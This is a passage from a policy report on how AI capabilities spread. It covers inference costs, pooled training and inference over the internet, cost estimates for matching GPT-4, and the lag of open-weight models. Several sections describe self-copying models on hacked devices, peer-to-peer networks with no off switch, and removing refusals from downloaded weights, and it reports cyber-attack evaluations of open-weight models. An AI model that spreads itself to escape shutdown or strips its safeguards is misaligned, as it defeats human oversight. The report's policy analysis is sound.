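But each time the chip reads the weights, it can generate the next token for many conversations at once. Its speed is then limited by arithmetic, which takes two operations per parameter for each token. At 40% of its top speed, the H100 could generate about 2,700 tokens a second, and a million tokens would cost 30 cents. Real costs fall between these figures because each conversation needs its own cache, and the chip's memory can hold only a limited number of them.

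Epoch AI found that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, at very different rates for different tasks. A tenfold fall over those 23 months is 3.3x a year, well below the 5x to 10x a year in *The Price of Progress*. Both findings can be right, because "more than tenfold" is only a lower bound, and a fall of 5x to 10x a year would have cut prices 22-fold to 83-fold over the same period.

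Estimates can also differ because the price per token and the price per answer can change at different rates. Epoch AI has found that the average length of reasoning models' output grows fivefold each year. If the price per token falls 3.3x in a year while answers become five times longer, an average answer costs 50% more. The answer may also be much better, so a fair comparison has to hold quality constant and count every token used to produce the answer.

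These are also market prices, which can fall because hosts accept smaller profits or rise because customers compete for chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* reports that by September the two companies were looking for existing data centres of only 20 to 30 megawatts, because they can spread inference over many small sites while they wait for larger ones. They were therefore competing for the kind of capacity that a smaller host might have rented.

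A customer who pays by the token needs a host's permission to use a model. If the model is open-weight and one host refuses, the customer can try another host or rent a server, but those companies can refuse too.

### Why free weights don't give everyone the same capability

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) examines what happens if models improve mainly by using more compute for each answer (inference compute). It cites research in which ten times as much inference compute improved performance about as much as three to ten times as much pre-training compute. The gains often stopped after inference compute grew by a few orders of magnitude. They are largest for tasks with many steps or with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and programming.

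If a model needs 100 times as much computing for each task, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. Anyone who gets the weights for free avoids the cost of training but still pays the full cost of running the model. Ord concludes that open-weight models would matter somewhat less, for good and ill, and that stealing a closed model's weights would bring a smaller economic benefit.

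How much this limits someone depends on how many tasks they have. Suppose a model normally writes 20,000 tokens per answer at $1 per million tokens, so each answer costs 2 cents. Spending 10,000 times as much on one important problem would come to $200. Doing the same for 100,000 problems would cost $20 million, half the cost of the reference run at current rental prices.

Ord makes an exception for misuse that requires high performance on only a few tasks. More models could then reach the necessary level, including some trained with relatively little compute. In his hypothetical example, a model trained with 1e24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute to match one trained with 1e27 FLOP. The developer would first have to find a method that keeps improving performance over such a large increase.

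Running many agents in parallel is also expensive because each one needs its own cache. An agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, usually with software tools. If 1,000 agents each need 16 gigabytes to hold 20,000 tokens, their caches take up 16 terabytes, about 400 times as much as the weights of the 72-billion-parameter model they share. That would fill 200 H100s with 80 gigabytes each and cost $600 an hour. Better methods could shrink the caches several-fold, but running all 1,000 agents would still require a small data centre. An individual with the same weights on two gaming cards could run only one or two such agents at a time.

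### Running one model on many people's machines

A group without a data centre can split a model's layers between its members' computers. Petals, an open-source system from researchers at the Russian technology company Yandex and several partners, does this over the internet, in a pipeline like the one Pluralis used for training. According to *Import AI 354* (Clark, 2023), the user's computer keeps only the parts that turn text into numbers and back, which are less than 3% of the weights of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model. Willison writes in *Petals* that he downloaded 8 of BLOOM's 352 gigabytes when he tried the system.

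Clark reports that Petals works better than offloading, in which one computer keeps most of the weights in ordinary memory and moves them to the graphics card as needed. Offloading is slow because the card has to receive the whole model again for every token. Petals sends only intermediate results over the network.

These results are small enough to send over a home connection. A model with the width of Pluralis-8B sends 5,120 numbers per token between hosts, or 82 kilobits at 16 bits each. A typical home connection uploads them in about 1.4 milliseconds. Pluralis had to compress its traffic because it sent thousands of tokens at once, but a model writing an answer sends one at a time.

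The delay between hosts limits the speed much more, because the model can't start a new token until the last one has passed through every host. If each step between hosts takes 50 milliseconds, a 72-billion-parameter model on three computers can generate at most about seven tokens a second. K3's weights would fill 63 cards with 24 gigabytes each, and every token would spend more than three seconds travelling between them. An answer of 20,000 tokens would take over 17 hours, even if the cards needed no time to compute. The hosts could serve other users in the meantime, so the network might produce a useful amount of text, but each user would wait just as long.

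Anthropic tried the approach on much weaker machines in October 2026. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), its researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model between 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 20,000-token answer would take about 14 hours. One gaming card could hold the same model and run it far faster. The experiment shows how little each machine has to contribute, which matters because a great many cheap devices have poor security and someone could take them over without paying for them.

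CNews' *Anthropic использовала подход «Яндекса» для исследования безопасности ИИ* (2026) reports, citing Yandex representatives, that Anthropic used the method described in Petals. It also says that researchers at the University of California, Merced, used Petals in 2026 to make this kind of inference more efficient. Better software can give more work to fast hosts and choose shorter routes between them, but it can't eliminate the time data takes to travel.

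### Whether anyone could shut such a model down

Kryś and colleagues consider what pooled inference would mean for governments that want to be able to stop a dangerous AI system. They argue that publishing a model's weights doesn't let everyone use it on a large scale, because that takes specialised chips that most people can't afford and that companies usually keep in data centres. A government that wanted to stop large-scale use could therefore go to the companies running those data centres, even after thousands of people had downloaded the weights.

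A peer-to-peer network could remove the option of shutting a model down. The participants' machines assign the work among themselves, check one another's results and replace any machine that leaves, without a central server. Closing one data centre would remove only some of the machines, and no single company would be responsible for the rest. Kryś and colleagues think the problem would be worse with agents, which can keep acting without a person directing each step. They say people who work on decentralised AI recognise the lack of an off switch but have no clear solution.

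The argument that pooling weakens government control applies to large-scale use of large models. People can already run a 30-billion-parameter model on a gaming card, with no data centre for a government to close, so pooling changes nothing for models of that size. At the other extreme, K3 running on 63 home computers would be hard to shut down but nearly useless for urgent work. Pooling would weaken control most for models that fit on a handful of good machines, where the delays are tolerable. A network could then run many copies, each on its own small group of computers, and support far more use than any one member could.

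Data centres may also become a weaker point of control even without a peer-to-peer network. Ord points out that inference, unlike training, doesn't need one enormous site, so many more companies can provide it. A government would have to watch all of them, and checks on customers' identities would be less effective.

Networks of home devices still depend on internet providers. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying that a model able to spread itself across hacked devices would be hard to stop because there is "no centralized point to shut off". But they also cite a partial success against Mirai, an earlier malicious program that took over devices such as cameras and routers. When internet providers quarantined infected customers, 92% of the infections disappeared within 14 days, compared with 74% when customers received no notice. Slowing a network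 down is therefore easier than switching it off. The same method would be harder to use against volunteers, who want to take part and may be doing nothing illegal.

### A model that nobody can download

Pluralis wants contributors to own a model jointly, which works only if none of them can leave with a copy. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company would prevent this. Each participant holds one stage of the model, as in Pluralis-8B, but someone could leave and rejoin under new names until they had seen every stage, then put the stages together.

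The method repeatedly changes the weights on both sides of each boundary between stages, in ways that cancel out. Suppose one stage multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies the result by 5, for a total of 30. The participants double the first number and halve the second, giving 12 and 2.5, which still multiply to 30. Later they multiply the first by 4 and divide the second by 4, giving 48 and 0.625. Someone who copied the first stage when it was 12 and the second when it was 0.625 has a useless model that multiplies by 7.5 instead of 30.

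In a real model, V is the table of weights through which results leave one stage and U is the table through which they enter the next. The participants choose a random table T that has an inverse, and replace

V with V × T

U with T⁻¹ × U

They then delete T. V × T × T⁻¹ × U equals V × U, so the model's answers don't change. But a V from one time doesn't work with a U from another unless the thief can reconstruct all the random tables used in between.

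Long and colleagues tested this on two small open-weight models, with 0.5 billion and about 1 billion parameters. After 10,000 changes, the models' prediction error was almost unchanged. Making a change every 30 seconds slowed inference by 3% and used 10% more memory. A thief who combined stages from different times and tried to repair the model by further training needed at least 60% as many tokens as training it from scratch. If that proportion also held for the reference run, the repair would cost around $24 million.

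At one change every 30 seconds, 10,000 changes take only three and a half days, while a model running for a year would go through about a million. Each change introduces tiny rounding errors, so a long-running network would have to keep them from building up. Long and colleagues propose ways to do this for models that store numbers at lower precision, where rounding matters more.

A thief with enough machines could get around the protection. Long and colleagues assume that no attacker can hold every stage at once, and expect an attacker to have fewer machines than the model has stages. In a GPT-4-scale network of 27,000 machines and 280 stages, an attacker with about 1,700 randomly assigned machines would have a better than even chance of holding at least one in every stage at once. At $2,500 each, the graphics cards would cost about $4 million, a tenth of the cost of training the model.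 The network could allow each participant into only one stage, but it would need a reliable way to detect one person posing as 1,700 participants. The method would therefore protect better against individual contributors than against a rich company or a government.

If it worked, nobody could train away the model's refusals on their own machine. The network might also block dangerous requests, if its members agreed on rules and the software enforced them. It would be no easier to shut down than any other peer-to-peer network. The model would disappear only if so many participants left that at least one stage was no longer held on any machine.

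The method can't protect a model whose weights are already public, and it doesn't stop anyone from copying a model through its answers.

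## Combining the estimates and checking them against what has happened

The estimates for the four causes of capability proliferation fit into a single formula. For a developer who wants to match an existing model t years after its release, the final training run costs

cost = C × w / (a^t × h^t × d)

where C is the cost of the original run. Each year, the compute needed falls by a factor of a, and the computing that a dollar buys grows by a factor of h. The distillation saving d is 1 if the developer has no teacher model. The extra work caused by pooling, w, is 1 on a single cluster.

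### What it costs to match GPT-4

GPT-4 cost up to $100 million to train, according to press reports. Suppose that algorithms improve 4x a year, which is within the 3x to 6x range for good public methods, and that chip performance per dollar improves 49% a year. A developer with one cluster and no teacher model could then have matched GPT-4 in March 2026, three years after its release, with 3.3e23 FLOP. The run would cost about $470,000, less than 1/200 of the original cost, and 256 H100s could finish it in 37 days. Renting those chips at $3 an hour each would cost about $680,000, which is similar to the estimate from the trends.

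The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the assumptions | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|
| None | $470,000 |
| Algorithms improve 1.57x a year | $7.8 million |
| Algorithms improve 3x a year | $1.1 million |
| Algorithms improve 6x a year | $140,000 |
| Chips improve 36% a year | $620,000 |
| Chips improve 66% a year | $340,000 |
| Distillation saves a factor of 3 | $160,000 |
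| Distillation saves a factor of 6 | $79,000 |
| The developer is a year behind the best methods | $1.9 million |
| Contributors pool their machines, with losses like Covenant-72B's | $1.2 million |

The rate of algorithmic progress affects the cost most. Changing it from 3x to 6x a year changes the cost eightfold, while the whole range for chips changes it less than twofold. Pooling multiplies the work by about 2.5, because 17 replicas need 1.7 times as many operations as one to learn the same amount, and Covenant AI left about 30% of the updates unused. The organiser may still pay less than $1.2 million if contributors lend their machines for free.

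The run costs $11 million if every assumption except the 1.57x rate takes its least favourable value, and $17,000 if they all take their most favourable values. Neither combination is likely, and a cost between $100,000 and $2 million seems reasonable for a competent team on a rented cluster.

Startups, research institutes and rich individuals could afford that, but the final run is no longer the main expense. Ten engineers, as many as Marin employs, would cost $3 million a year at an assumed $300,000 each, and experiments usually take more computing than the final run. The whole project would therefore cost several million dollars. Using as much computing as GPT-4 did (2e25 FLOP), instead of only matching its performance, would still cost $30 million to $40 million for the run alone, so only well-funded companies, governments and a few donors could pay for it.

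Anyone combining these estimates can easily count the same saving twice. MIRI's catch-up rate at GPT-4's level, 8.6x a year, already includes some distillation. Over three years it gives a 636-fold saving, 2.9 times the 216-fold saving from the 6x rate. That factor of 2.9 is about what distillation saves on its own, so anyone who starts from 8.6x should set d to 1. Pricing a run at today's rents and then subtracting the improvement in chips since 2023 is also double counting, because today's rents already include that improvement.

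### Models that have matched GPT-4

Epoch AI publishes models' scores on its capability index, along with estimates of their training compute where it has them. We can therefore compare the compute used to train models that match GPT-4 with the amount the 4x rate predicts for their release dates.

| Model | Released | Score | Compute used (FLOP) | Compute predicted (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.0 | 2.1e25 | – |
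| Alibaba's Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 125.7 | 3.0e24 | 3.8e24 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1-70B | July 2024 | 125.5 | 7.9e24 | 3.2e24 |
| Microsoft's Phi-4 | December 2024 | 131.2 | 9.3e23 | 1.9e24 |

The prediction is within a factor of 2.5 each time. Phi-4 did better than predicted, but Microsoft trained it largely on text written by other models, so distillation probably accounts for some of the saving. Meta used more compute than predicted, although it had plenty of money and staff. These comparisons are only a partial check, because the index uses the same statistical method that produced the 6x estimate.

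### Why Covenant-72B fell short

If better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by 3x a year, matching GPT-4 in March 2026 should have taken about 7.8e23 FLOP. Covenant-72B, released that month, used 4.8e23 FLOP, so it should have been only slightly weaker than GPT-4.

Covenant-72B was much weaker than GPT-4. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt. Lidin and colleagues measured 67.1% for Covenant-72B with no examples and 67.4% for its chat version with five. The five-example scores are the fairer comparison, and on those the chat version made 2.4 times as many mistakes as GPT-4. Other test conditions may still have differed, since each developer tested its own model. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, warns that most published MMLU scores come from developers and that the number of examples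 varies. Differences in testing could explain a few points of the 19-point gap, but hardly all of it.

Covenant AI would have needed roughly 7 to 26 times as much compute to match GPT-4 with its own recipe. That is between 3.3e24 and 1.3e25 FLOP, or 4 to 16 times the predicted amount. We estimated this range from scores on Epoch AI's index and the rates at which Meta's Llama models improved with compute. Covenant-72B isn't on the index, but LLaMA-2-70B, which did about as well on the tests given to both models, scores 113.1, which is 13 points below GPT-4. In the Llama 2 family, a gain of 15 points took about 10 times the compute, and in the Llama 3.1 family, a gain of 13.5 points took 32 times.

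If training over the internet accounts for a factor of 1.7, a factor of roughly 2 to 9 remains, most likely because of the recipe and the data. Lidin and colleagues report that in small experiments, models trained with their method did better on MMLU and the ARC science tests than models trained on the same data in the ordinary way. Covenant-72B's MMLU score rose late, after training on a small amount of better text, which also suggests that data was a weakness. Microsoft's Phi-3-small, from April 2024, used less than half of Covenant-72B's compute and scores 121.3 on the index, 8 points above LLaMA-2-70B.

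Covenant AI also chose an unusually large model for its compute, training Covenant-72B on only about 15 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio in open-weight models has grown 3.1x a year since 2022, and that recent models use about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio, or roughly 400 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the same compute would train a 14-billion-parameter model on 5.7 trillion tokens. The smaller model's error in predicting text might be slightly higher, so the choice of size doesn't explain Covenant-72B's poor scores. But each replica would need about 225 gigabytes of memory during training instead of 1.2 terabytes, so more people could take part, and the finished model would run on one gaming card.

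The estimate of $470,000 therefore applies only to teams with very good methods and data. With a recipe and network as efficient as Covenant AI's, matching GPT-4 would cost $7 million to $26 million at current rental prices. Most of the saving since 2023 depends on knowledge that a new group may not have, even if it can get the chips.

### How far open-weight models trail

Most people who want a capability will wait for someone else to publish a model that has it. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months. For January to May 2026, it put the average at four months.

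To calculate the lag, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and looked for the most recent date when the leading model was not clearly better. It repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores to allow for uncertainty, and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This test is generous, because a model can pass it even if it is probably worse. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

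The gap looks longer still when measured in points. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released eight and a half months apart by OpenAI. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, for example, scored 151.6, between GPT-5, released eight months earlier, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier.

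Developers can also prepare for a public benchmark more easily than for a private one. *How far behind are open models* compares the dates when closed and open-weight models first reached the same score on each benchmark. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, reached several scores in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 matched 4.3 months later. The analysis finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. It also finds that the gap was smallest when R1 came out in January 2025 and has grown since.

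The private figure may be somewhat too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosts, whose software can make the models perform worse. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks. Even so, the analysis suggests that the gap on real work is probably larger than on any benchmark, because the leading companies learn from more customers and have less need to tune their models for tests.

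Other comparisons fall within this range. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and by six to seven months on cyber tasks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) gives a shorter lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 when the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

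All these figures give the age of the closed models that open-weight models have already matched, not how long it will take to match today's best. The figures also exclude unreleased models, and Epoch AI notes that leading companies don't always release their most capable ones. Open-weight models are therefore further behind the best models inside those companies than the figures show.

An average can also be a poor guide to a particular capability. GPT-4 kept its lead over open-weight models for much longer than three or four months. By index score, Qwen2-72B almost matched it after 15 months and Llama 3.1-405B overtook it after 16. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports a similar delay of more than a year on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks.

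### Why the biggest spenders usually get there first

Pilz and colleagues offer a simple model of why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead. They start by assuming that each actor spends a fixed amount on training, everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and nobody can use an AI model trained by someone else. A capability appears once performance passes some threshold.

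Every improvement in chips or algorithms reduces the spending needed to reach a given level of performance (the access effect) and raises the performance that a given budget can achieve (the performance effect). At any date, the actor with the largest budget has the best model, so it passes each new performance threshold first. Smaller actors pass the same threshold later, when the leader already has a better model.

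The model gives a formula for the delay if we add a constant rate of improvement. When the computing and the methods together improve by a factor of g a year, a follower reaches the leader's present level after

delay = ln(leader's budget / follower's budget) / ln(g)

With algorithms improving 4x a year and chips 1.49x, g is about 6. Suppose the leader spends $100 million on a run. A company with $5 million would match the result after 20 months, and a small group with $50,000 after 4.3 years. By then the leader's $100 million would buy 2,000 times as much effective compute as it did at the start. The real process is less smooth because algorithmic improvements usually arrive as separate inventions, as Pilz and colleagues point out.

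Real developers break all three assumptions, though the effects are not all in the same direction. Leaders have increased their spending. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020, a small fraction of what GPT-4 reportedly cost. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that large investors double their spending on training every two years. At that rate, the delay for a follower with a fixed budget grows by about two months each year.

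Leaders also keep some improvements to themselves. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2 described the model's design, data and algorithms, while the 2023 report on GPT-4 gave almost no such information. Google, Meta and Amazon design their own chips, which their own teams can probably use earlier and more cheaply than customers can.

The third assumption is the least accurate, and its failure helps followers. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, just short of the 150.0 that GPT-5 had scored less than six months earlier. Moonshot used an estimated 5.8e24 FLOP, about one-eleventh of what OpenAI used for GPT-5. If algorithms improve 4x a year, a follower with that little compute should trail by 21 months. If distillation reduced the compute needed fourfold, the delay would fall to nine months. Epoch AI labels its compute estimate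 for GPT-5 speculative, so the calculation is rough, but followers are clearly closer than they would be if they relied on their own computing alone.

More compute doesn't guarantee a better model either. xAI's Grok 4 used nearly eight times the compute of GPT-5, by Epoch AI's estimates, and scored 147.4. Some new capabilities also need little compute. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which took about 1e20 FLOP, a thousand times less than GPT-3. Their claim that large investors reach new capabilities first therefore holds best for general-purpose models and for developers with similar methods.

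### When better performance stops helping

The leaders' advantage also depends on better performance being useful. In the early 2000s, programs that read handwritten digits were already more than 99% accurate, so later improvements hardly mattered. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Near a ceiling, the performance effect gives the leader almost nothing, while the access effect still helps everyone else, so the followers catch up.

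The task, rather than the technology, may limit how much a better model helps. If a company wants to sort its customers' emails and a GPT-4-level model makes almost no mistakes, a better one adds little. A programmer commenting under *How far behind are open models* had access to Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes used Qwen3.6 27B, a small open-weight model. Regardless of the gap in test scores, the smaller model was good enough for the boring work, and because it needed close supervision, the programmer continued to understand the code.

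Leaders can remain dominant after others match their performance. Pilz and colleagues mention companies that build an AI model into products people already use, which makes switching inconvenient. In direct competition, a small advantage can be worth a great deal, as when one trading firm reacts slightly faster than another. Their model therefore implies that everyone eventually gets a capability if its performance has a ceiling, but that the leader may keep winning contests without a ceiling even as its rivals' models improve.

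Benchmarks also have a maximum score, which can make the lag look shorter than it is. Once the best closed models score close to 100% on a test, open-weight models can approach their scores while falling further behind on harder work.

### What pooled training adds while open releases continue

Anyone can already download models far stronger than any that a decentralised project has pre-trained. Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, while Covenant-72B would probably score about 113, a wider gap than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5. A pooled project therefore adds almost nothing to the most advanced capabilities people can obtain now.

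Pooled training is unlikely to catch up with DeepSeek soon. DeepSeek used 2.9 times as much compute for V4-Pro in April 2026 as for V3 sixteen months earlier. If its compute keeps growing at that rate, its models will use about 8.5e25 FLOP at the end of 2028. A pooled run of 2e25 FLOP is possible by then, but less likely than not, and it would be only as effective as about 5.5e24 FLOP of centralised training. With equally good methods, the pooled model would be roughly two years behind DeepSeek's.

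Pooled training also gives participants experience that would matter if weights became harder to get, and it lets them choose the training text and publish it, which few companies do. Pooled machines can also fine-tune or run an existing open-weight model. But removing a model's refusals doesn't require a network, since one person with the weights and a few rented chips can do it.

### If developers stopped releasing weights

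Some developers have begun to withhold the weights of their best models. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but released Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own services. Alibaba did the same with Qwen3.7-Max in May, though it has continued to publish the weights of smaller models.

If one company stopped releasing open-weight models, it would make little difference. In February 2026, the best open-weight models from Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai and DeepSeek scored between 146.5 and 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, so users would have lost less than a point if the leader had stopped. But all four companies are Chinese, and the Chinese government could stop them all with a single decision. That loss would be considerably larger, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an American open-weight model from August 2025, scores 140.8.

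If every major developer stopped releasing weights, people would keep the ones they already had. After two years, a lag of 4 to 10 months behind the frontier would become 28 to 34 months, unless people improved the old models themselves. They would probably do that rather than train new models from scratch, because pre-training takes the most compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7e24 FLOP to train, about 20 times as much as Covenant-72B, and a pooled network could add post-training to it without repeating that work. So far, though, the evidence that pooled reinforcement learning improves an already strong model is weak, since INTELLECT-2 seemed to do no better than the model it started from.

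Eventually the old base models would hold people back, and someone would have to train new ones. Methods would probably spread more slowly too, because developers now publish many of them alongside their weights. If the methods available to outsiders improved only 2x a year, matching V4-Pro at the end of 2028 would take about 1.5e24 FLOP on one cluster. A pooled network would need about 4e24 after losses, eight times the compute of Covenant-72B. If the largest pooled run grew 1.7x to 5x a year, it would reach 2e24 to 4e25 FLOP by then, so a pooled network might match V4-Pro. It would be much less likely to do so if its recipe were as far behind as Covenant AI's, because it would then need between 1e25 and 4e25 FLOP.

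Even in this case, there would be alternatives to pooling. Renting chips for 1.5e24 FLOP currently costs about $3 million, and Marin has already completed a larger run on donated chips. If companies decided for commercial reasons to stop releasing weights, universities and donors could continue to publish models without a decentralised network. Pooled training would become important only if cloud companies and donors also refused to supply the computing, or if governments prevented them. It might then be the only way to train a new open-weight model, but the result would probably be years behind the closed frontier.

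## Judging how much danger wider access adds

A model years behind the frontier can still add to catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm on the scale of a pandemic or a long power outage. How much it adds depends on what its users could do without it and how well everyone else has prepared.

### More actors, more chances of misuse

Every new holder of a dangerous capability is another person or group that might intend harm or be careless. If n actors hold the capability and each has an independent chance q of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is

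1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose q is 1 in 1,000. Ten actors then create a yearly risk of about 1%, and 1,000 actors create a risk of 63%.

Independence is a doubtful assumption because the same facts affect everyone's chances. For example, if the capability turns out to be too weak for a real attack, every attacker fails. The right-hand column of the table allows for this with an even chance that nobody can succeed and an even chance that each actor's q is 1 in 500, which keeps the average at 1 in 1,000.

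| Actors | Yearly risk if their chances are independent | Yearly risk if the capability may be too weak for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 43% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

With 10,000 actors, both columns average ten catastrophes a year. But in the right-hand column there would be either none or about twenty, so the formula overstates the chance of any catastrophe and understates how bad the worst case is.

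The danger also depends on who gains access. The few people who want to cause mass harm matter far more than the millions who don't, so wider access is most dangerous when it brings a capability within those few people's reach. Falling costs can do this gradually, but publishing a model's weights does it in a day for anyone with a suitable machine.

Safeguards also change q. If a closed model has a million customers and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the yearly risk is about 10%, much lower than the 63% from 1,000 people who each have a 1 in 1,000 chance because they hold an unrestricted copy. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that developers can't see how people use downloaded weights on their own machines. Developers can forbid harmful uses in a licence, but malicious users can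 easily ignore it.

It may also be unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong. Kapoor and colleagues note that open-model developers and their users have no settled way to divide responsibility for safety. A peer-to-peer network would make responsibility harder to assign, since Kryś and colleagues expect it to be difficult to shut down and to have no obvious point of accountability. If a pooled model helped someone carry out an attack, the blame might fall on the organiser, any of a hundred contributors or whoever fine-tuned the model. A contributor who expects little of the blame has little reason to insist on safety tests before the model is released.

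### Comparing a model with what people already have

The marginal risk of open models is the risk they add beyond that from closed models or existing technology, such as web search. To estimate it for a particular kind of misuse, Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and what resources they have.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models.
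3. Assess the defences that exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (Kapoor et al., 2024) sets out six steps for assessing how much risk open models add. It applies them to seven earlier studies of misuse and finds that only one covered all the steps. The other six studies may still be right about the danger, but they did not show that open models increase it.

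Kapoor and colleagues also applied the method to two threats. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models ran on ordinary devices and made it easy for non-experts to produce such images. They judged it to be low for the automated discovery of software flaws. Attackers already had good tools, and as of early 2024 nobody was known to have used an open model for this maliciously. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would use them.

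The estimate of added danger depends heavily on what a model is compared with. Attackers can usually use the leading closed models only with safeguards in place, so an open-weight model may be the best tool available for an attack even if it is well behind the frontier. But a model produced by pooled training adds almost no risk while people can download much stronger ones.

Comparing each new model only with the one before it can also hide a large total increase in risk. If each of twenty releases raises an attacker's chance of success by 5% relative to the previous release, every release looks harmless, but together they raise it 2.7-fold. An analyst should therefore also compare new models with what people had at a fixed earlier date.

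The search for evidence in the fourth step suits common harms, such as scams, better than rare catastrophes, because nobody can wait for AI-assisted pandemics to happen before assessing the risk. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover unforeseen dangers, and they leave out scenarios in which an AI system takes control. The method also doesn't include a way to weigh risks against benefits, so it isn't enough to decide whether a developer should release a model.

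Kryś and colleagues recommend this method for decentralised AI and take no position on whether decentralisation is good overall. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised AI stays well behind the frontier and defenders can develop adequate protection.

### Staying ahead of attackers

Some attacks work only if the attacker is ahead of the defenders. For example, a software flaw is useful to an attacker only until users install a patch. If defenders have already used a stronger model to find and fix the flaws a weaker model can find, an attacker gains little from the weaker model.

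Heim and Pilz argue that the advantage of the largest AI investors can protect everyone else. These investors usually encounter a dangerous capability first, because cheaper computing and better methods improve their models too. They can then warn governments and build defensive tools before the capability spreads. They can also afford to run many more copies of their models than most attackers can.

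The time available for this has shortened in cyber security. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The best open-weight model it tested, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

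The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those that normally require a decade of experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February at every level of difficulty. The higher figure comes from simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. GLM-5.2 got only as far in these as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. UK AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and because a model may fail through poor long-term planning rather than a lack of cyber skills.

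Whether open-weight models trail the leading models by four months or seven can determine whether defenders have time to prepare. Suppose a hospital needs six months to replace a vulnerable system after a leading model finds the flaw. If open-weight models take seven months to catch up, the hospital finishes with a month to spare, but if they take four, attackers have two months to use the flaw. This assumes the hospital learns of the flaw as soon as the leading model finds it, which depends on the developer sharing access or results.

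In Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concluded from these measurements that the balance between attack and defence is about to change. Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits if people see open ones as dangerous. Still, the measurements are the British government's, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also put the model's cyber ability level with that of Opus 4.6 in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

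The lag could grow again. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen. AISI warns that its figures don't predict when open-weight models will match them.

Kimi K3 had not done so by that summer. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in part of the Chrome browser, K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome. The leading models did so on 20 tasks on average.

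K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI infer that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it initial access. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so we know little about how reliable K3 is. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. An attacker who can try many times doesn't need a reliable model, but on a real network each failed attempt could alert the defenders.

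Repeated attempts at an attack are cheap. According to UK AISI, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the other three, but an attacker could run it about 71 times for the price of one run with Opus.

These results weaken the assumptions behind Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate for software flaws. Defenders still have access to better tools, but their lead is only months. The best open-weight models can also now do much more than find flaws.

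### What the safeguards on open-weight models stop

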